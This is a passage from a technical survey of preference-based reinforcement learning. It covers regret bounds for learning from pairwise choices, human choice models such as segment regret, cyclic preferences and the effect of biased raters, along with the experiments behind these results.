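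There are two versions. The first centres the noise on the current estimate, and its regret is of order √(κd³T). The second centres the noise on zero, so it explores without favouring behaviour that the chooser seems to like. It may show bad rides throughout the session, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. But when it finishes, it recommends the best policy for the average of its estimates, and with high probability the gap to the true best policy is at most of order

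√(κd³ / T)

Halving this gap takes four times as many queries, and keeping the same gap with twice as many features takes eight times as many. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues call this a last-iterate guarantee, but it bounds simple regret, because it concerns the recommended policy. They leave open whether one algorithm could provide both guarantees. A policy picked at random from those of the first version would have a similarly small gap on average, but any particular pick could be bad.

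Both results assume that reinforcement learning can find a nearly optimal policy for any weights, with high probability. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for small environments and some other special cases. For robots, researchers use standard algorithms that usually work but offer no such guarantee.

Another version of the method reduces the chooser's work by asking questions in batches. It collects pairs of runs until they could shrink the confidence set by a fixed factor, then builds a batch of questions by repeatedly picking the pair that would shrink the set's volume the most. With five features of total length at most 1, a discount of 0.9 and a batch whenever the determinant of V would double, 1,000 rounds produce at most about 71 batches. Batching increases the regret bound only by a constant factor.

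Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the first version and its batched variants on a simulated pole on a cart, with a program choosing between trajectories. All of them performed about as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. The version that selected its questions scored highest and needed far fewer answers. But in the worst case, any method with regret of order √T needs a number of answers proportional to T, so the theory does not guarantee this reduction.

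### Starting from stored comparisons

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also aims for low simple regret, because people usually judge a system by its final performance. Its method, PSPL, starts from N stored comparisons and then asks about K new pairs of trajectories. Like dueling posterior sampling, PSPL draws an environment and a utility from its belief twice, and compares the best policies for the two draws. It finally recommends the best policy for the most probable environment and utility.

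With high probability, the simple regret is at most of order

√(δ₂ S² A H³ / K)

where H is the length of a run and δ₂ limits the probability that a policy based on the stored comparisons alone would be poor. The proof assumes that a rater made the stored choices with a known level of competence. One number describes how accurately the rater knows the true reward, and another how consistently they choose according to what they know.

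δ₂ falls exponentially with N. A hundred stored comparisons from a rater who errs at most 10% of the time reduce the bound by a factor of about 9,000. The size of the environment does not affect this factor, although a hundred comparisons could hardly reveal the right action in each of a thousand states. The bound is therefore most credible when the stored runs already cover the situations that matter.

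The exact belief is too hard to compute, so the practical version of PSPL approximates each draw by fitting the model to a random subset of the answers and randomly shifting the initial belief. The theorem does not cover this approximation. In simulations of RiverSwim and the car in the valley, with a simulated rater comparing whole trajectories, PSPL outperformed dueling posterior sampling and the method of Pacchiano and colleagues, which is still feasible in such small problems. That last method was at a disadvantage because, unlike the other two, it did not start from the stored comparisons.

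### How few answers could be enough

An upper bound on regret leaves open whether a better method could manage with fewer answers. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, answer this for decisions with a single step. In their main example, a program decides which of several language models should respond to each prompt. It learns from T comparisons between two models' responses and then has to commit to a policy. Roy, Ren and Yu prove that the best achievable simple regret is of order

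√(d / T)

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexible the available policies are. It is the largest number of prompts for which one can name two models each, such that every combination of these choices belongs to some available policy. With ten types of prompt and complete freedom to assign models to them, d is 10.

The lower bound comes from differences too small to detect. With ten types of prompt and 1,000 comparisons, each type gets about 100. Suppose that on each type, one model is better than the others by √(10/1,000) = 0.1 units of utility. It then wins 52.5% of its comparisons, but the share of wins in 100 comparisons typically varies by five percentage points by chance. Any method will therefore often pick the wrong model, and each mistake lowers utility by 0.1.

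The upper bound comes from a method that estimates the probability p that one model beats another on a given prompt. The method picks each pair with a probability proportional to p(1 − p), so close contests get more comparisons. But if every win probability lies between 10% and 90%, the closest contest gets at most 2.8 times as many comparisons as the most one-sided one. The method therefore improves on choosing pairs uniformly by a constant factor and doesn't improve the rate of convergence.

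The two bounds depend on d and T in the same way, but their constants are extremely far apart. With five models, ten types of prompt and win probabilities between 10% and 90%, the upper bound only drops below one unit of utility after more than 10²⁰ comparisons. The result establishes how regret scales, but it is no use for deciding how many comparisons to pay for.

The proof requires all win probabilities to be bounded away from 0 and 1, and the error in their estimates to shrink faster than T^(−1/4). It does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be correct. If the model is wrong, regret is measured using the Bradley–Terry utilities whose implied win probabilities come closest to the true ones. The proof does not cover policies that act over several steps, where each action determines the next situation.

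The method is practical to run. Roy and colleagues replayed recorded choices, some made by people and others by GPT-4, between whole responses from six language models. After 100 comparisons, their method matched nearly 80% of these choices, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing. On a newer collection of choices between five leading models, neither approach did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons.

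### Are choices less efficient than rewards?

The factor κ in the earlier bounds suggests that learning from choices could be thousands of times slower than learning from rewards. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, show that this cost need not grow with the length of the session. Their algorithm, GINOP, selects options directly, with no environment to learn. It fits a utility f to the answers and shows the pair that maximises

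f(x) + f(x′) + uncertainty about f(x) − f(x′)

The first two terms favour good options, and the third favours pairs that provide new information. Like information gain, the third term is zero for a pair of identical options.

κ drops out of the main term because of what happens as learning succeeds. Both options in a query are then close to the best, so the gap between them is close to zero. This is where the logistic curve is steepest and the frequency of each answer responds most strongly to a change in utility. Lopsided pairs, which reveal little about the size of the gap, become rare.

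For a utility that is a weighted sum of d features, the regret is of order d√T + κd³, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term matches both the lower bound for choices and a known bound for learning from rewards. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that choices can be as statistically efficient as observed rewards, in the sense that regret grows at the same rate in both cases, though one choice may still convey less than one numerical reward.

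The second term no longer depends on T, but it can remain larger than the first for many queries. With ten features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes it after about 230,000 queries if utilities lie between −1 and 1, and after about a trillion if they lie between −5 and 5.

The theorem assumes that the true utility belongs to a known class of functions and that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The class can be very general, but efficient algorithms exist only for some classes, such as weighted sums and the smooth functions used in Gaussian processes. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 comparisons, GINOP outperformed most earlier methods. One earlier method for smooth functions, which also avoids the dependence on κ, performed about as well as GINOP.

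### What learned representations break

Most of these proofs share three assumptions: some utility function in the chosen class explains the choices, the features stay fixed, and the algorithm uses the correct formula for turning utility gaps into choice probabilities. Methods that learn a representation can violate the first two. The third can fail for any method, for instance when preferences are cyclic or someone corrupts the answers.

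If the true utility lies outside the class, collecting more answers does not remove the approximation error. Suppose the best available approximation is off by up to ε for some trajectories. The machine could learn this approximation perfectly and still recommend a policy that is 2ε worse than the best one, because it may overrate the chosen policy by ε and underrate the best one by ε. This problem arises, for example, when a passenger avoids motorways but the representation cannot distinguish them from other roads.

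The proof no longer holds when the features change. The matrix V adds up feature differences from all past queries, so the machine has to recompute V whenever FB-PbRL retrains its representation B. Recomputing V does not restore the proof, because the features also depend on the same answers. A network can fit its features to accidental patterns in 2,000 choices, and the uncertainty formula does not account for this.

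Some of these methods keep partial guarantees:

| Method | Assumption that can fail | What is still provable |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 method | Fixed features, since new clusters appear during learning | Eventual discovery on the RiverSwim chain |
| ANOLE | The right task vector is among the candidates | If it is, and the preference predictor is correct, at most two wrong answers never give it more than two contradictions |
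| FB-PbRL, changing only the task vector | Utility is a weighted sum of the entries of B | The search is convex before rescaling, so it can find the vector that best fits the recorded choices |
| FB-PbRL, also changing F and B | Fixed features | No comparable guarantee |
| Few-shot preference learning | Fixed features, since the whole reward network adapts | No comparable guarantee |

The task vector that best fits the recorded choices may not produce the best policy. The choices may be too few or too similar to identify the right vector, and the pretrained policy may perform poorly for the vector that the search finds. The regret bound for OpTI-BFM comes closer to guaranteeing the best policy, but it applies to numerical rewards, not choices.

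Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounds require far more choices than are used in practice. FB-PbRL's task vector has up to 100 entries. With d = 100, a κ of 10 and a target gap of 0.1 units of utility, the simple-regret bound for randomised exploration requires about a billion choices, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. FB-PbRL learned useful policies from 2,000. Its tasks may be much easier than the worst case, but the bounds do not guarantee that its policies are close to the best.

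A designer could recover part of the theory by freezing the representation after retraining and basing the confidence set only on answers collected afterwards. The features would then be fixed before the new answers arrive, as the proofs require. If the frozen features also captured the person's utility and reinforcement learning could find a good policy for any weights, the guarantee for randomised exploration would apply again. But the machine could not use the earlier answers as evidence about the weights, and it would have to start again with new answers each time the representation changed.

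## How people choose, and what happens when the choice model is wrong

Most guarantees for learning from choices assume that a person compares the total utility of two behaviours and errs in a known way. Methods that ask people to compare segments of behaviour usually also assume that a segment's utility is the sum of the rewards collected in it. Experiments with people cast doubt on both assumptions.

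### Judging decisions as well as rewards

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments earn −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each equally often. But someone who can see the goal will probably prefer the segment in which the robot gets closer to it.

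Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to how far each segment falls short of the best possible play. They call this shortfall the segment's regret, although it concerns one segment and not a whole learning process. If actions have predictable results, then

segment regret = V(start) − (reward in the segment + V(end))

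where V is the highest return obtainable from a state. The robot starts at V = −5. Two steps towards the goal bring it to −3, so the segment regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away bring it to −7, and the segment regret is 4. The model puts minus the segment regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of utility, so it predicts that people pick the segment towards the goal 98% of the time.

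The two models can also predict opposite choices. A car speeding towards a brick wall loses no reward until it hits the wall, while a car that avoids the same crash but gets scraped has already lost some. The summed-reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash.

When results depend partly on luck, segment regret compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action available. By this measure, a lottery ticket is a bad purchase even if it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question.

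What a machine can learn also depends on how people choose. Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the robot's −1 into +1 but leaves the difference in total reward between any two segments of equal length unchanged. If people chose by summed reward, the machine could not tell these two rewards apart from any number of such choices, yet with +1 per step the best policy never reaches the goal. Choices based on segment regret do distinguish them, because a step towards the goal is a good decision at −1 per step and a bad one at +1. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind always identify the best policies, even if the chooser never errs.

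The researchers tested the idea on people with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 for each step on an ordinary road. Participants learned these rules, played the game themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

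Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. Segment regret also predicted unseen answers better, with an average loss (−log P) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answer, so neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable because participants could also answer "same", for which the loss is at least 0.69.

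Both models always led to a near-optimal policy with about 180 choices or more, but with 18 to 90 choices, the segment regret model did so more often. Which model was used therefore mattered most when there were few choices to learn from, as is usual for a new task.

Segment regret is harder to compute because V changes with every reward tested. The researchers approximated it by calculating in advance what the machine would encounter from each state under each of a set of policies, then taking the best of these policies under the current reward. Comparing whole trajectories can avoid this problem. If both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the two models make identical predictions.

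### Training the chooser to fit the model

A designer who wants to keep the simpler model can try to get people to follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this, again with people comparing segments of a delivery game. They displayed each segment's regret or summed reward next to it, taught people to calculate one of these numbers, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

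| Intervention | Target | People (intervention, control) | Choices moved towards target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Segment regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Segment regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
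| Training, then a new game | Segment regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Wording | Segment regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the number has little practical use, because calculating it requires already knowing the reward. Training is more realistic, especially when people learn the rule in one game and apply it in another. In that setting, training worked for summed reward but not for segment regret. The researchers suspect that the longer calculation tired people out. They also note that untrained people already chose largely by segment regret, which left less room for training to shift their choices.

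Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better learned rewards, but their results include an exception. People trained to add up rewards followed that model closely, but the machine learned worse policies from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what summed-reward choices can reveal, so getting people to follow a model does not help if their choices then leave out information the machine needs.

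The wording of the question had small effects that were hard to control. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the rewards collected and the van's final position, including the effects of luck, but the answers moved significantly towards segment regret, which ignores luck. Most conditions had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, so one or two unusual participants could account for some of the differences.

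### The same question on a different screen

People's choices can depend on how the options are displayed as well as on the question asked. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) showed 31 people pairs of whole trajectories in which a simulated robot drove past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, in a video from above, and in a video from the standing person's viewpoint. They could follow their own taste.

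Participants gave the same answer in virtual reality and on a flat screen 69% of the time. Their answers for the two kinds of video matched 67% of the time, so switching to virtual reality changed answers about as often as switching between videos. The study never repeated a pair on the same display, so it can't separate the effect of the display from ordinary inconsistency. A person who picks their favoured option 80% of the time, regardless of the display, would give the same answer on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeated pairs. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain all the disagreement.

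The direction of the disagreements suggests that the display had some effect. When answers differed, people using a flat screen tended to favour shorter, straighter paths that passed closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. They also trained one policy on each set of answers. Over 1,000 runs, the policy trained on answers given in virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy trained on answers to the overhead video. With only one policy per display, some of that gap may be due to chance in training.

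People can also disagree with the reward that researchers use to grade their choices. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare segments of a simulated robot arm opening a window. They show one pair in which the segment with the higher return looks clumsy or indirect, and report that most volunteers preferred the other segment in comparisons of this kind. They do not report how often this happened overall. The interface displayed each segment's return as a tiebreaker, and the delivery-game experiments showed that displaying such a number can make people's choices agree with it more often. Without the display, the volunteers might have disagreed with the reward more often.

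These answers are misleading if the only goal is an open window. But someone who has to live with the robot may be willing to give up a few points of return for graceful movement, in which case the answers aren't mistakes.

Some answers are plain mistakes, and they can do a lot of damage. In a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues had a program compare segments and flipped some of its answers at random, regardless of how hard the pair was to judge. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts with 10% of answers flipped, and in about 2% with 15% flipped. Their own method, which starts from a rough hand-written reward and learns only a correction from the choices, succeeded in 99% and 46% of attempts, respectively. A reasonable starting reward therefore provides some protection against wrong answers, but not enough for reliable success when 15% are wrong.

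### People who are still finding out

A passenger who has never taken the coast road cannot know how much they will like it, so their early choices are partly guesses and may change with experience. In 2019, Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this problem as the assistive multi-armed bandit. A person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns about them from the results. A machine tries to help, but it sees only which options the person chooses, not how much they enjoy them.

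Suppose the passenger enjoys 90% of rides along the coast and 60% of rides on the motorway, but doesn't know these rates. They take the same road again after a good ride and switch after a bad one. The machine records coast, coast, motorway, motorway, motorway, coast. If its model assumes a fixed preference, three choices of each road suggest that the passenger is indifferent. If its model includes this rule instead, it can infer the result of every ride except the last. The coast had one good ride and one bad, and the motorway had two good and one bad.

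Without help, this passenger would leave the coast road, the better one, after every bad ride, so in the long run they would take it 80% of the time and enjoy 84% of rides. A machine that keeps count of the results it infers from the passenger's choices could eventually recommend the coast road every time, raising the share of enjoyable rides to 90%. Chan and colleagues found, using simulated people, that someone who does better alone is not always easier to help. Choices that reveal what the person has just experienced are useful to the machine, even if they are poor choices.

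A standard Bayesian update on a series of pairwise choices treats the first answer and the fiftieth as evidence about the same utility, so a person's early guesses keep their full weight even after the person has learned better.

### When choices form a cycle

So far, there has always been some utility to find, even if the machine misreads it. Cyclic choices leave no such utility. Suppose three policies, D, E and F, drive a car in different styles, and a passenger rates them on three qualities:

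| | Speed | Smoothness | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 2 |

60% of the time, the passenger picks the ride that is better on two of the three qualities. D beats E on speed and smoothness, E beats F on speed and scenery, and F beats D on smoothness and scenery.

Suppose people choose D over E, E over F, and F over D, each 60% of the time. No utility function can give the more frequently chosen option the higher utility in all three pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% chance of being chosen means a utility lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so adding the three leads would put D's utility about 1.22 above itself.

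A program will fit a utility anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fitted utility gives the closest possible match to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, D, E and F get the same utility and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If D and E make up 45% of the queries, E and F another 45%, and F and D only 10%, the model ranks D highest and predicts that D beats F 61% of the time, when F actually beats D 60% of the time.

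The winner thus depends on which pairs the machine shows, so a query rule that concentrates on certain pairs can decide the outcome. Asking more questions in the same proportions only increases statistical confidence in that result.

One way to define "best policy" here is to allow mixtures. Suppose the car picks D, E or F at random before each ride, with a probability of 1/3 each. Against D, this mixture wins 50% of the time when it picks D, 40% when it picks E and 60% when it picks F, for an average of 50%. By symmetry the same holds against E and F, so no policy beats the mixture more than half the time. An equal mixture of only D and E would lose to D 55% of the time.

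For any finite set of policies, at least one such unbeaten mixture exists. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit a policy and the passenger picks the winner. If a single policy beats all the others, the mixture consists of that policy alone.

However, an unbeaten policy can have a lower expected return than an alternative. In comparisons of single runs, the steady policy A from the first section is unbeaten against B despite its lower average. A passenger may also not want a driving style chosen at random every morning. Random choice makes more sense when the cycle comes from disagreement within a group, because each member gets their preferred ride some of the time.

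### The Markov decision contest

A machine cannot list and compare every policy when there are thousands of states. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to such environments. In its setting, the Markov decision contest, a function M gives the strength of preference between any two moments, where a moment is a state together with an action. M is positive if the chooser prefers the first moment, and swapping the two reverses its sign. For example, M could be the probability that the chooser picks the first moment, minus ½.

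Let x(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends on action a in state s in the long run. The policy is optimal if, against the shares x′ of every other policy,

Σ x(s, a) · x′(s′, a′) · M((s, a), (s′, a′)) ≥ 0

A random moment from the optimal policy is, on average, at least as good as one from any other policy. An ordinary reward is the special case where M is the difference between two rewards.

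Colaço Carr and colleagues prove three results, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states, wherever it starts:

- A policy that looks only at the current state can be optimal, even against rivals that remember everything that has happened. It may need to choose its actions at random, which is never necessary with an ordinary reward.
- A linear program finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of state–action pairs. With ten states and five actions, it has 61 variables, although there are almost 9.8 million policies that assign one fixed action to each state.
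- A simpler iterative method, hedged policy iteration, approaches an optimal policy at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds. (The proof also requires that the environment does not move through its states in a fixed rhythm.)

In each round, hedged policy iteration scores every moment by how it compares, on average, with the moments the current policy produces. It uses these scores as a reward and makes actions that lead to a higher total reward more likely. Because the policies can keep cycling from round to round, the method returns a policy that divides its time among moments as the policies from all rounds did on average.

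The most that any rival can gain against this policy is

4 · M_max · τ · √(ln|A| / K)

where M_max is the largest possible strength of preference, |A| is the number of actions, and τ reflects how long the environment takes to forget its starting state. With M_max = ½, τ = 10 and five actions, about 257,000 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, which means that no rival wins more than 55% of comparisons. These are rounds of computation, not questions to a person, because the theorems assume that M is already known.

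The researchers tested a deep-learning version and a variant of it on 13 simulated robot tasks, with runs of up to 2,048 steps and preferences supplied by a program. On the 11 tasks with ordinary rewards, the main version learned significantly faster than an earlier method, SPPO, on six tasks and slower on one, while the variant was faster on seven and slower on one. SPPO averages its feedback over a whole run, which makes it harder to tell which actions helped.

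Only the other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one of them, a walking robot's tall moments were preferred to its fast ones, fast moments to stable ones, and stable moments to tall ones, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each. Both new versions learned faster than SPPO on these two tasks, and did so again when they had to learn the preferences from 100,000 simulated comparisons.

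That is far more than a person could answer, and the setting also requires something people find difficult. It assumes that preferences between long runs are determined by average preferences between single moments. A passenger who would accept two sudden stops but objects to a third violates this assumption, unless the state includes a count of stops.

### When more answers cannot repair the loss

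Even when a true utility exists, the answers may deviate from it for any of the reasons above. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much these deviations harm learning. In each of K rounds, the machine runs its current policy once and a fixed reference policy once. M sources, such as different people or automated raters, each pick the trajectory they prefer. An ideal chooser would prefer the current policy's trajectory with probability p*, but source m does so with probability pₘ. For each source, the sum of |pₘ − p*| over all K rounds is at most ω.

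Regret here is the lost probability of beating the reference policy, summed over the rounds. When the machine knows how the environment responds to actions, Shi and colleagues' method keeps it to the order of

√(K / M) + ω

ignoring logarithmic factors. The √(K / M) comes from random errors, which average out as the number of sources grows. The ω does not shrink with more sources. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. (If the machine must learn the environment's responses too, the upper bound has further terms.)

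The table shows the bound for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Average deviation per answer | Total deviation ω | Regret, 1 source | Regret, 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| 1 percentage point | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| 5 percentage points | 500 | 600 | 510 |

A hundred sources reduce the regret by more than 80% when the deviation is 0.1 points, but by only 15% when it is 5 points.

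A method that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can fail to achieve these rates, with regret of order ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With a deviation of one point per answer, that is 100 × 100 = 10,000, the worst possible result. Such a method comes to treat a biased estimate as accurate and keeps acting on it. The method of Shi and colleagues gives less weight to answers about behaviour for which its estimates are still uncertain, where a bias would have the most influence.

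More rounds help only if the deviations shrink over time. If ω stays at 500 while K grows to a million, the average loss per round becomes tiny. But if every answer remains off by five points, ω reaches 50,000 over those million rounds and the average loss stays at about five points per round.

Suppose an ideal chooser would prefer policy A to the reference 50% of the time and policy B 55% of the time, but every source underrates B by five percentage points. The answers about B then look the same as the answers about A, and no analysis of them can show that B is better. The sources' errors may go in different directions and partly cancel out, but the worst-case bound does not assume this. If all the raters watch the same overhead video and it makes close passes look harmless, adding more raters will not reveal the problem unless some of them see the robot from where the person is standing.
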